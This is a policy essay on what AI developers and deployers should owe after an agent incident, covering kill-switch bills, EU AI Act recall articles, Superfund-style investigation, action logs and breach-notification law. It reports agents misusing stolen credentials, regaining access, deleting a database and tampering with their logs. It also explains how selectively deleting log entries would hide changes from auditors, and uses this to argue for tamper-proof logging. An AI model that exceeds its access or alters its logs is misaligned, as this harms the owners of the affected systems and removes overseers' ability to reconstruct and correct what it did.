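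The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would let the government halt dangerous deployments. The bill also includes independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The publication Transformer reported on 4 December that neither this act nor two similar proposals had become law. Of those two, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

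That liability clause is the only provision in these American proposals that directly addresses harm already done to outsiders. It would let a victim sue for money, but someone would first have to discover the harm and trace it to a developer.

### Britain: conditions for switching back on

The British proposal comes closest to making a company do some work after the stop. Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) proposed adding a clause, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let ministers take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems that data centres use or deploy, in an emergency. An emergency exists when a minister has reasonable grounds to believe that AI has caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that this poses a catastrophic risk to infrastructure, national security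 or human life.

The minister would have to explain the shutdown to Parliament within seven days. Before the data centre could resume operations, its operator would have to complete a "post-mortem" process that includes reporting the incident and taking measures to prevent it from happening again.

This condition on restarting gives the authorities leverage, because an operator loses money every day its data centre is off. As drafted, the required work is meant to prevent another incident, but a legislator could add repairing the effects of the last one to the list in a few words. The work also falls on the data-centre operator, who may know little about what a customer's agents did elsewhere.

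Under Sobel's clause, an operator or provider could apply to the High Court if officials used enforcement powers against it. The court could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements or order compensation. The compensation appears to be meant for companies whose business the government interrupted without good reason. The clause gives no similar route to people harmed by the AI system.

Sobel argued in the Commons on 2 June that Britain was not truly sovereign while it could not act in an AI emergency, as Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records. MPs debated the bill two weeks later. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones tabled another emergency-shutdown amendment, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. Its spokesperson explained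 that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

The government has since moved toward handling incidents. On 12 October, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government tabled an amendment a week later, meant to help it understand how AI cyber incidents occur and stop them recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described an October clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere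 in the world. An authority with such access could in principle build an action inventory that no victim could build alone. Legislation that has yet to be written would determine whether the authority shared it with victims.

### The EU AI Act: stopping, correcting and recalling

The EU's AI Act is law, but its stop requirement does not apply yet. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. "Safe state" could be read to mean that the system should not halt halfway through a transaction, but it would be a stretch to apply it to transactions completed the day before.

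Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform the system's distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

"Corrective action" in Article 20 means correcting the AI system, not repairing the harm it caused. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 400 applicants because of a fault. The provider can satisfy Article 20 by fixing the tool and telling the employers who use it. The article does not require anyone to tell the applicants or reopen their applications. The employer might have to do so under another law, such as discrimination law, but not under the AI Act's stop and recall articles.

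The Act's definition of recall has the same limit, since it too covers only the system. General-purpose models have separate provisions. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask their providers to take measures to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These measures also act on the model and its future use.

The National Law Review reported that amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products. Many agents will fall outside these duties even then. For example, an assistant that sorts email, like the one that emptied Summer Yue's inbox, is not normally a high-risk system.

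### The instruments against the cleanup duties

| Instrument and status | Finding out what happened | Telling people | Repairing effects | Deciding when the work is done | Who pays for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced July 2026) | Preserve weights and telemetry after an order | Incident report to government in 15 days; notice of the order to operators and users | No duty | Audit checks compliance with the order only | No provision; fines for violations |
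| AI Emergency Button Act (blocked in Senate, September 2026) | None described | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (introduced September 2026) | Standards for agent inventories and action logs, voluntary for most | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (introduced September 2026) | Agency monitors advanced systems | None described | Removes capabilities or destroys the system, not its effects | Agency oversees the destruction | None described; penalties for violations |
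| Anthropic's draft (circulating, autumn 2026) | Outside evaluators review developers and models | Major incidents reported to Commerce | None described | None described | None described |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, SAFE AI draft (not law in December 2026) | Evaluations of models | Transparency reports (FRONTIER) | None described | None described | Developer liability to third parties (SAFE AI) |
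| Sobel's UK clause (government rejected a kill switch, September 2026) | Post-mortem by data-centre operator | Minister reports to Parliament in seven days; operator reports incident | Measures against recurrence only | Post-mortem required before restart | Court may compensate the operator or provider |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 20 (high-risk duties from December 2027) | Provider investigates causes of a risk | Authorities, distributors and deployers | Corrects, withdraws or recalls the system only | No provision for effects | No provision in these articles |

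### Objections to stop mandates, and whether they apply to cleanup

In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin, who supports a shutdown law in principle, pointed out that killing an agent after a cyberattack leaves in place the flaws it has found, the attack tools it has built and its foothold in the victim's network. Marlin runs an AI-security company that sells safeguards, so he has an interest in stricter rules, but the OpenAI case, in which later agents used material that earlier ones had left behind, supports his point.

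Other critics oppose the mandate itself. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*) that an official off switch for an information system is extraordinarily dangerous if the government abuses it. According to the article, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of fears for free speech. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) see a danger in the uncertainty about who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified.

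Lieu replies that the federal government needs clear authority and a clear process. That is a good answer to the June episode, when the government used a law written for something else. It is less reassuring about the 48-hour petition, because the company must keep its system off while the Secretary who issued the order reconsiders it.

A cleanup duty would raise this worry in a weaker form, because it would not take a service away from anyone. But if officials could order the deletion of what an agent has published, they might use that power to remove material they dislike. Such orders would have to be limited to changes that somebody can show the agent made, and the owner of the affected system should have a say.

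The CyberScoop commentary objects on security grounds, comparing the kill switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device from the US National Security Agency with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. Marlin also worries about security, because criminals could try to steal the switch, hold it for ransom or fake a shutdown order.

The comparison is weak because, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, and the company would carry out the order. Anthropic could already switch off its hosted models in June without any new mechanism. The concern about dependence is stronger. If banks and power grids come to depend on agents, a mistaken shutdown could be a disaster, and the bill requires the Secretary only to consider the risk to critical infrastructure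 when writing the rules.

A badly designed cleanup duty could be worse for security than a stop mandate. If developers had to reverse their agents' changes remotely, they would need standing permission to write to their customers' databases, and that access would be a very attractive target for attackers. Requiring the developer to hand over records and pay for the work, while the system's owner makes the changes, would avoid most of this danger. Hugging Face repaired its own servers and probably would not have wanted OpenAI to do it.

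Critics also point out that American law can't reach everyone. Thierer notes that it does not govern Chinese systems, and Marlin that criminals can run open or foreign copies of models. The British government made a similar argument. This seriously limits any stop mandate, but it matters less for cleanup, because the effects are on victims' systems, often in the same country as the deployer. A court can order a local deployer to repair the damage even if a foreign developer ignores the court. If nobody can trace the agent, neither a stop mandate nor a cleanup duty can be enforced.

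There is less agreement about which systems the requirements should cover. CyberScoop's commentary calls revenue and computing power poor proxies for how dangerous a rogue agent is. Paul, by contrast, objected that the open-ended mandate in Kennedy's bill could cover search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected the proposal, saying it would cause further delay, and insisted that a kill switch is only an emergency shut-off, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

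Both complaints would also apply to a cleanup duty. A developer's revenue is an especially poor guide to what an agent leaves behind, and a $100 million damage threshold would have excluded the DseWiki moderator. A duty triggered by an agent's effects would cover him, but it would also cover the makers of very ordinary software. Scaling the duty to the size of the incident could limit the burden. A clinic whose tool changes a few records would have to correct them and tell the patients, and only large incidents would involve a regulator.

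Thierer also predicts that companies will meet the government's requirements and then stop competing on safety, and that burdensome rules will put American developers at a disadvantage. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a supporter of the bill, answered that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust systems their makers can control. Neither offered evidence specific to AI. Thierer's worry would apply to a cleanup duty that consisted of filing forms, but less to a duty to pay the actual cost of cleanup, because a company can always reduce that cost by causing less damage.

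The draft bill on Ted Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its role. This contradicts concerns, also reported by Reason, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The sponsors did use the incident to argue for the bill, and on 6 August, in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu cited continuing hacks as a reason to pass it within the year. But they had written the text before the incident was announced, which may be one reason it fits the incident so poorly.

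The CyberScoop commentary opposes the bill but recommends mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability frameworks once the government finishes developing security standards for agents. Liability for damage would help the owner of a broken system more than anything in the bill.

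## Finding out what the agent did

Every later step of a cleanup depends on an inventory of the agent's actions, but the proposed stop requirements would do little to produce one. Even the AI Kill Switch Act would make companies preserve telemetry only after an emergency order. Superfund investigators also tend to arrive after the event and reconstruct their list from soil samples and old paperwork. Hazardous-waste and recall laws, by contrast, make companies keep records before anything goes wrong.

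### Superfund: reconstructing the list afterwards

According to EPA's *The Superfund Site Assessment Process* (2025), the agency often learns of a release from local residents, state agencies or tribes. Investigators first carry out a preliminary assessment, using existing information about how a plant or dump handled its waste, which chemicals it probably used, how those could spread, and who might be exposed. They generally take no samples. If the assessment suggests a threat, they inspect the site, taking samples to find out whether chemicals have escaped and identifying the people, animals and plants exposed. EPA uses the results to score the site from 0 to 100, and a site that scores 28.50 or more can go on the National Priorities List.

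The detailed study, called the remedial investigation, normally comes after listing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Remedial investigation/feasibility study and selection of remedy* requires a plan for the number, type and location of samples. Investigators assess how much waste there is, how concentrated, persistent and mobile it is, and how well they can identify its source. They may work in phases, using early results to decide where to drill next. The purpose is to collect enough data to choose a remedy, so they do not have to account for every drum.

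Urgent work can start sooner. The Congressional Research Service explains that short-term "removal" actions against immediate risks do not need the same in-depth study. Hugging Face similarly cut off the agents' access before it had finished its timeline.

Soil samples seldom show who sent the waste, so EPA can also demand information. Section 104(e) of CERCLA lets it require documents from anyone who has or may have relevant information about the waste, the release or a party's ability to pay for a cleanup. EPA's *Superfund Information Request Letters* notes that receiving a letter does not make someone a responsible party. The agency compares the answers with the wastes found at the site to work out who may have contributed them. If officials have a reasonable basis to suspect a release, they can also enter the site and adjacent property to take samples. A court can impose fines of up to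 $25,000 a day, since raised for inflation, on anyone who unreasonably refuses to comply.

When an agent enters someone else's system, the system's owner has no comparable power over the agent's developer. Without a lawsuit or a criminal investigation, Hugging Face could only ask OpenAI for its agents' traces.

Superfund investigations are slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that EPA took an average of 9.4 years from discovery to evaluate and process the nonfederal sites it listed in 1996. They also miss contamination. GAO's *Superfund* (2010) describes a neighbourhood in Manville, New Jersey, where creosote from a former wood-treatment plant had contaminated the soil and groundwater under people's homes. EPA's sampling had limits and the creosote had moved, so crews found more of it than expected once they started work. GAO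 put the total cost at $338 million, against an estimate of $105 million, and part of the gap arose because the estimate covered only construction. *Superfund* (Gómez, 2025), GAO's testimony to the Senate, still listed newly discovered contamination among the causes of delay.

### Manifests, vehicle numbers and lot codes: tracking from the start

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main US law on handling hazardous waste, requires a form called a manifest to travel with each shipment. The form lists the type and quantity of waste and gives handling instructions, and everyone who takes charge of the shipment signs it.

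The system works by comparing what one party sent with what another received. EPA's *Paper Manifest Sunset Rule; Modification of the Hazardous Waste Manifest Regulations* (2026) describes three reports that companies must file when the two don't match:

- an exception report, if the producer of the waste never gets back a final signed manifest from the receiving facility
- a discrepancy report, if the facility receives a significantly different quantity or type of waste from what the manifest lists
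- an unmanifested waste report, if waste arrives without the required papers

The compliance publisher J. J. Keller explains that a large producer must look into a missing copy after 45 days and file an exception report after 60. The missing signature alerts the producer, so EPA does not need to watch every truck.

Hazardous waste records are often poor. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's e-Manifest System* (2026), fewer than 0.5% of manifests each year from 2019 to 2024 were electronic, although the national electronic system opened in 2018. For the rest, handlers copied figures from paper. About 40% of the roughly 356,000 identification numbers for waste producers on manifests from 2022 to 2024 were invalid. About 800 manifests listed volumes above 1,000 tons, more than a shipping container can hold, and four listed close to a million tons. Many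 errors came from a misplaced decimal point or the wrong unit. EPA has proposed ending paper manifests two years after it issues a final rule. Waste Dive reports that the waste industry argues the agency lacks the legal authority to do this and that the change would be cumbersome.

Recalls depend on numbers attached to the product. Since the 1981 model year, cars sold in the United States have carried a 17-character vehicle identification number that encodes the maker, model year, factory and a serial number. A carmaker that traces a faulty part to one factory in one month can use these numbers to list the vehicles to recall, and registration records link each vehicle to its current owner. Food and medicine companies use lot codes, which are less precise because everything from the same production run shares one code. A shop can use the code to find which packets to take off the shelf, but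 usually not to find who bought the others, and a recalled lot normally contains many sound products too.

Data-breach law mostly requires records made after the event. Article 33(5) of the GDPR requires an organisation that controls personal data to document the facts, effects and remedial action for every breach, even one too minor to report, so that the data-protection authority can check whether it followed the rules. Article 30 also requires a standing record of the kinds of personal data the organisation holds and who receives them. Neither article specifically requires a log of who opened which file, and a company without one may have to assume that an intruder copied everything within reach.

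Tracking takes work for every shipment, including the great majority that arrive safely. Investigation is needed only when something goes wrong, but it can take years and depends on surviving evidence. Superfund investigations can start late because many chemicals stay in the soil for decades. Many computer systems, however, overwrite their logs after weeks or months, and an agent with enough access can delete them in seconds. So the case for tracking from the start is stronger for agents than for waste.

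### What an action inventory has to hold

Suppose a company puts an AI agent to work on its billing and stops it after six hours because customers have started to complain. The agent has taken 600 actions: 400 edits to the company's customer records, 120 emails to customers, 60 refunds and 20 changes in a supplier's ordering system. Some are wrong and many are fine, but the company does not yet know how many actions of each kind the agent took.

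The inventory has to show what the agent did, where, when and to whom, which agent made each change, and what was there before. No single record contains all of this.

| What the inventory needs | The agent's own log | The target system's log | Credential records (who issued which access to whom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The agent and the task it was working on | The account it used, which staff may share | The link between the account and the agent |
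| Time | When the agent sent the command | When the change took effect | When the access began and ended |
| Target system | Every system it tried to reach | Only the system that keeps the log | Every system the credentials could open |
| Change made | What the agent asked for | What the system did | Nothing |
| Previous state | Only if the agent read the record first | Often, if the system keeps old versions | Nothing |
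| Affected person | Sometimes a name or address | Usually a customer or account number | Nothing |

The first two logs can disagree even when both are accurate. At Hugging Face, where most of the 17,600 actions failed, a list of attempts would have greatly overstated the repairs needed. For the billing agent, the company's database is better evidence of which edits went through, and the agent's log is better evidence of why the agent made them.

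The previous state matters most for repair. If the agent cut a customer's discount from 15% to 5%, an entry reading "discount set to 5%" records the change but leaves out the 15% needed to restore it. The 20 changes at the supplier will probably be the hardest to record, since the company can see only what the supplier chooses to share.

Records of the credentials issued to an agent are useful mainly for deciding where else to look. They set an outer limit on the search, as a property line does for a site inspection, but only if the agent used no other access. OpenAI's agents used credentials they had found or stolen, so a list of issued credentials would not have included the systems they reached that way.

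### Linking an action to an agent

A supplier that finds a strange order in its system needs to know whose agent placed it. Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an agent a unique ID, which could be linked to the person or company responsible for that copy. They compare it to a car licence plate. The ID would also connect sub-agents to the agent that created them, which matters if an agent divides a harmful task into pieces that look harmless on their own.

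Existing tools do part of this. If the billing agent logs in to the supplier with an access token, the supplier can trace the token to the company's account. But other services don't recognize the token, so nobody could use it to follow the agent from the ordering system to the email provider. It also cannot connect a sub-agent to its parent. An IP address is weaker evidence, because addresses change and several users can share one.

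An attacker could steal an agent's ID, and IDs are only useful if the services that agents visit recognise them. Chan and colleagues also think it is probably infeasible to link individual mouse clicks to an agent, and ask whether linking groups of actions would work better. For a cleanup, the useful unit is the completed change. An identifier for each change would work like a vehicle number and let the company pick out the bad ones, whereas a single identifier for a six-hour session would work like a lot code and mark all 600 changes as suspect, including the good ones.

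### What agents record now

Most publicly described agent systems keep some history of their actions. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public sources, mostly research papers along with technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Of these, 37 clearly described records of what the agent did, but only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an effect outside the system. Only one clearly described a way for someone to challenge an action, and it came from general work on contestable AI, not from a working agent.

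These counts cover only public information. One person coded the sources, the sample favoured those with plenty of technical detail, and companies may have controls they do not publish. Still, the pattern makes sense because developers keep these records to find bugs and measure success. A coding agent's history can show every file it edited without recording why a shared file was part of its task. An email agent's history may show that it sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient.

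The person affected usually has even less information. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator can hold a complete technical record while the affected person has no notice, no reference number for the action and no way to get a correction. The 120 customers would have the billing agent's emails, but those emails might not show that an agent wrote them.

### Following a bad change onward

An inventory of the agent's own changes is incomplete if other systems have copied or used the changed data. Suppose one of the 400 edits puts a wrong address on a customer's account. The next invoice run uses the address, the courier's database stores it, and a second agent reads it and updates a contract. None of these effects is among the 600 changes, because the billing agent did not make them directly, but its edit caused them all.

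Food companies have the same problem when a contaminated spice has gone into a dozen sauces, and they solve it by recording which lots went into which products. Cleaning up after an agent requires a similar link from each record the agent changed to whatever used that record later.

The problem is worse for agents that learn as they work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on 683 papers to study agents that update their own memory, skills or rules from experience. It traces how a stored observation can become evidence, then an instruction, then a standing rule, and finally grounds for using a tool. By then the harmful item may look nothing like the original, so searching for copies of the text could miss it.

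Chen and colleagues found that research concentrates on keeping bad information out and blocking it at the moment of use. Evidence on repairing what was derived from that information, or on checking that the repairs hold once the agent resumes learning, "remains sparse". They also note that one successful path is enough to prove that an attack works, while a recovery has to cover every place where the information could become active again. OpenAI's responders had a similar problem in July, when agents regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in a cache.

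### Estimating what the list has missed

The billing company's investigators now collect the logs. The agent's own log lists 570 changes, and the target systems' logs list 540 made from the agent's account. Of these, 513 appear in both, so the investigators have seen 570 + 540 − 513 = 597 different changes.

They can also estimate how many changes neither log caught. Biologists count the fish in a lake by a similar method, called capture-recapture. They mark the fish in a first catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch carries a mark. Here the target systems' logs are the second catch. Of the 540 changes in them, 513, or 95%, are also in the agent's log. If the agent's log caught 95% of those changes, it presumably caught about 95% of all changes, and 570 is 95% of 600:

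estimated total = 570 × 540 / 513 = 600

Three changes are therefore probably missing from both logs, though a standard formula that allows for chance gives a 95% range of roughly one to nine. To find them, the investigators could use sources that don't depend on the logs, by comparing a backup of the customer database from before the run with its present state and checking the refunds against bank statements.

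The manifest system's reports suggest how to handle the log entries. The 57 changes found only in the agent's log are like shipments that nobody signed for. In a real case some might be failed commands, but here they all took effect. The 27 found only in the target systems' logs are like waste that arrived without papers. They deserve the most attention because somebody used the agent's access and the agent has no record of it. The 513 matching entries still need checking for discrepancies, such as a refund of $50 in one log and $500 in the other.

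Matching errors distort the estimate. If the investigators failed to match 27 of the 513 shared changes because the clocks disagreed or the systems used different reference numbers, they would calculate 570 × 540 / 486, or about 633, and look for changes that never happened. Recording the same identifier for each change in both logs would prevent this. The combined total can also look good when the evidence from one source is weak. If the supplier refuses to share its logs, for example, the investigators have no second record of the 20 changes there.

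### When the agent alters its logs

The method assumes that the two logs miss changes independently, meaning that a change missing from one log is no more likely than any other change to be missing from the second. Ordinary faults can break this assumption. If a network failure stops both logs from recording for ten minutes, both miss the same changes and the estimate comes out too low.

If an agent deletes its own log entries at random, the estimate of its total actions changes little. Suppose it removed 170 of its 570 entries without regard to what the target systems had recorded. About 360 of the remaining 400 entries would also be in the target systems' logs, and 400 × 540 / 360 is still 600. The company would have fewer details, but it could still estimate how many actions were missing from the logs.

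Selective deletion is far worse. If the agent could read the target systems' logs, it could remove only the 57 entries that appeared nowhere else. Its log would then show 513 changes, all of them also in the target systems' logs, and the estimate would be 513 × 540 / 513 = 540. The investigators would conclude that they had found every change when 60 were still missing. An agent that could write to both logs could hide any number of changes in this way.

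Log tampering is a realistic worry, since it happened in the Hugging Face incident. Any estimate of what the agent did is of little use unless at least one log is out of the agent's reach. The simplest arrangement is for the target system to send each log entry immediately to a separate machine that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. The agent must not have access to that machine's credentials either.

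### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

A good action inventory is also a sensitive collection of data. The billing company's inventory would hold old and new addresses, refund amounts and the text of 120 emails. The GDPR requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. A thief would also find the inventory more convenient than the original database. Chan and colleagues add that attackers could use leaked activity logs tied to agent IDs to pick out valuable targets and learn which services an agent uses.

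Shi and DiFranzo recommend limiting what records are used for, who can see them and how long they are kept, and giving different readers different views of the same record. An auditor may need permissions and policy versions. A customer may need only the action that involved them, the authority the agent claimed, the company responsible and a way to get a correction. Each view would carry the same action identifier, so that discrepancies between the views could be detected. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity of the agent's owner and release it when someone needs redress, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

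Developers will object that traces expose their prompts, tools and methods. CERCLA has a workable answer to the same complaint from chemical companies. Information that EPA collects under section 104(e) is public unless the company shows, among other things, that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position. The company can never keep certain facts secret, including the health hazards of a substance, the place of disposal and monitoring data. A similar rule for agents could let the developer protect its prompts and source code, but not the list of records its agent changed or the systems it entered.

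Storing a record of each change should cost little. If an entry with the old and new values takes five kilobytes, all 600 changes fit in three megabytes. Screenshots, the agent's full reasoning and copies of large files cost more to store. Under Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act, companies will have to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, once those duties apply. Six months would be enough for the billing agent, whose customers complained within hours, but it might not be enough for a wrong entry that nobody reads until the next annual audit. A sensible compromise would be to keep the short record of each change for several years and the full trace for a few months, with a duty to preserve whatever still exists as soon as anyone stops the agent.

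## Telling the people affected

Once a company knows what its agent did, it has to decide whom to tell and how soon. Older laws set very different deadlines. A chemical plant has minutes to report a spill, while a company that loses Californians' personal data has 30 days to write to them. Most of these laws also treat reporting to an authority and notifying the people harmed as separate duties. AI incident rules have so far adopted only the duty to report to an authority.

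### The deadlines in the older laws

| Law | What starts the clock | Report to an authority | Notice to the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERCLA and its companion emergency-planning act (US) | Knowledge of a release above a set quantity | Immediately, to federal, state and local officials | Local newspaper notice, with no fixed deadline |
| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) (US) | Information that reasonably points to a hazardous product | Within 24 hours | As part of the recall |
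| Vehicle safety rules (US) | The manufacturer determines that a safety defect exists | Within five working days | Letter to each owner within 60 days of the report |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 (EU) | Awareness of a personal data breach | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Without undue delay, if the risk is high |
| California data-breach law | Discovery of the breach, or notice of it from someone else | Copy of the letter to the attorney general within 15 days of sending it, if more than 500 residents are affected | Within 30 calendar days |

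CERCLA's deadline is the shortest and the vaguest. The U.S. Code requires the person in charge of a plant or ship to report a release "immediately", but no statute or regulation defines the word. EPA's *Definition of Immediate for EPCRA and CERCLA Release Notification* cites the legislative history of the 1986 amendments, which put the ordinary limit at 15 minutes after the person in charge learns of the release. The Code sets the reporting threshold at one pound for any listed substance that has no specific threshold. EPCRA, the companion act, also requires a call to state and local emergency officials unless the release exposes only people on the site, according to the U.S. Code's *Emergency notification*. The caller gives the substance, an estimate of the quantity, and the time and duration, as far as anyone knows them. Gathering these details must not delay the emergency response.

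The neighbours get much less. Until the government writes rules on notifying people who may have been injured, the U.S. Code requires only "reasonable notice" through local newspapers. In 2015, when EPA widened the ways it could announce its own Superfund activities, one public commenter called newspaper notices "antiquated and frequently ineffective".

A manufacturer of household goods has 24 hours to report, but it can be hard to tell when the 24 hours begin. A firm that is unsure whether it has something to report may investigate, normally for no more than 10 days. After that, under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) treats the firm as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found. CPSC staff advise "when in doubt, report," and the agency's *Duty To Report Questions* encourages firms to report while they are still investigating.

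Carmakers must report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days of deciding that it affects safety. They write to owners later because they have to look up addresses and prepare a repair. If no repair is ready within 60 days, they send owners an interim letter and then a second one. The letter has to describe the defect, the danger, the free repair and how to complain to the regulator if the dealer won't do the work.

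Article 33 of the GDPR, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* (2016), lets an organisation report in phases when it doesn't yet have all the facts. The notice must describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records where possible, the likely consequences and the measures taken. An organisation that reports late must give reasons. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022* treats an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A processor, meaning a firm that handles data on someone else's behalf, must tell the organisation it works for about a breach without undue delay and without first judging whether the breach is risky.

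Article 34, *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* (2016), governs notice to individuals. If writing to each person would take disproportionate effort, the organisation must instead make a public announcement that informs them equally well, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains.

California added its 30-day deadline in January 2026 because the earlier standard, "without unreasonable delay", had left companies to decide what was reasonable. The statute's existing exceptions still apply. The letter must use set headings covering what happened, what information was involved, what the company is doing and what the recipient can do. A company may use email, its website and statewide media instead if letters would cost more than $250,000, if more than 500,000 people are affected, or if it lacks contact details. Among other states, Colorado, Florida and New York also allow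 30 days, while Texas allows 60.

### Has the EU changed the 72 hours?

The GDPR's breach-reporting rules have not yet changed, though a change is likely. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the proposal to amend the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council backed the Commission's 96-hour deadline and would require a report to the authority only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done when Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) appeared on 24 November.

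A lawyer at White & Case (2026) predicted that the extra day would make very little difference to most companies, because first reports are high-level anyway. The new threshold would matter more. At present a company must report unless it can conclude that a risk is unlikely, so it must report doubtful cases. Under the proposal it would not have to report them, and the authority would lose its main chance to disagree. Europe's data-protection authorities nevertheless supported both changes in February, according to the slide deck *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

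### What AI developers must report, and to whom

The EU's AI Act has two reporting rules. One of them, Article 55, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Nolan gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. These deadlines come from a code of practice on complying with the article, which OpenAI has signed. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

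Article 73 covers the Act's high-risk systems. A provider that establishes a probable link between its system and a serious incident must tell the national market surveillance authority immediately, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The article will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

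California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition covers theft of model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to elicit the deception. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered OpenAI's incidents. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so deception would have been the main ground for reporting it under SB 53, and the agents were taking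 a test at the time.

If a developer's model damages a system, none of these rules requires the developer to tell the system's owner. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries. The European reports also go to authorities. An official might still choose to tell the owner.

The wiki shows a second gap. As The Next Web points out, thousands of agent-written posts on a dormant site do not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. OpenAI still reported the episode to the Commission, perhaps because it read the rules broadly or wanted to be safe. Neither the code nor the Act would have got a message to the moderator.

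### Does breach law cover an agent's damage?

Breach law could fill part of this gap because it requires notice to individuals, but how much depends on how it defines a breach. Under the GDPR, a breach includes the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data as well as its disclosure. California's statute covers only cases where an unauthorised person acquired the data, or probably did.

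In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a software company's database, leaving car-rental firms unable to find their customers' bookings. Under the GDPR the loss of the bookings would be a breach. The software company, as processor, would have to promptly tell the rental firms, which would have to consider telling the data protection authority and the customers. California's law would not require a breach notice, because nobody took the data.

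The billing agent from the previous section is a more mixed case. Its 400 edits to customer records could be a breach under the GDPR if the company's safeguards failed and the wrong entries put people at risk, for example by sending invoices with bank details to old addresses. The edits would almost certainly not count as a breach in California. If one of the 120 emails contained another customer's account number and password, both laws might apply. The 20 changes in the supplier's ordering system involve no personal data, so neither law would require the company to warn the supplier, even though the supplier might ship the wrong goods the next morning.

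Breach law also puts the duty to notify on the wrong party for this purpose. It binds whoever holds the data, usually the victim of the intrusion. If the agents had exposed personal data at Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had to send the notices, at a time when it did not know who the intruder was. Lawyers at Foley Hoag wrote on Mondaq that it "is not yet clear" whether a company whose AI system causes a breach at a third party must notify anyone. One could argue that a developer becomes responsible for personal data its agents copy onto its servers, but that would not help a wiki moderator whose problem was unwanted pages.

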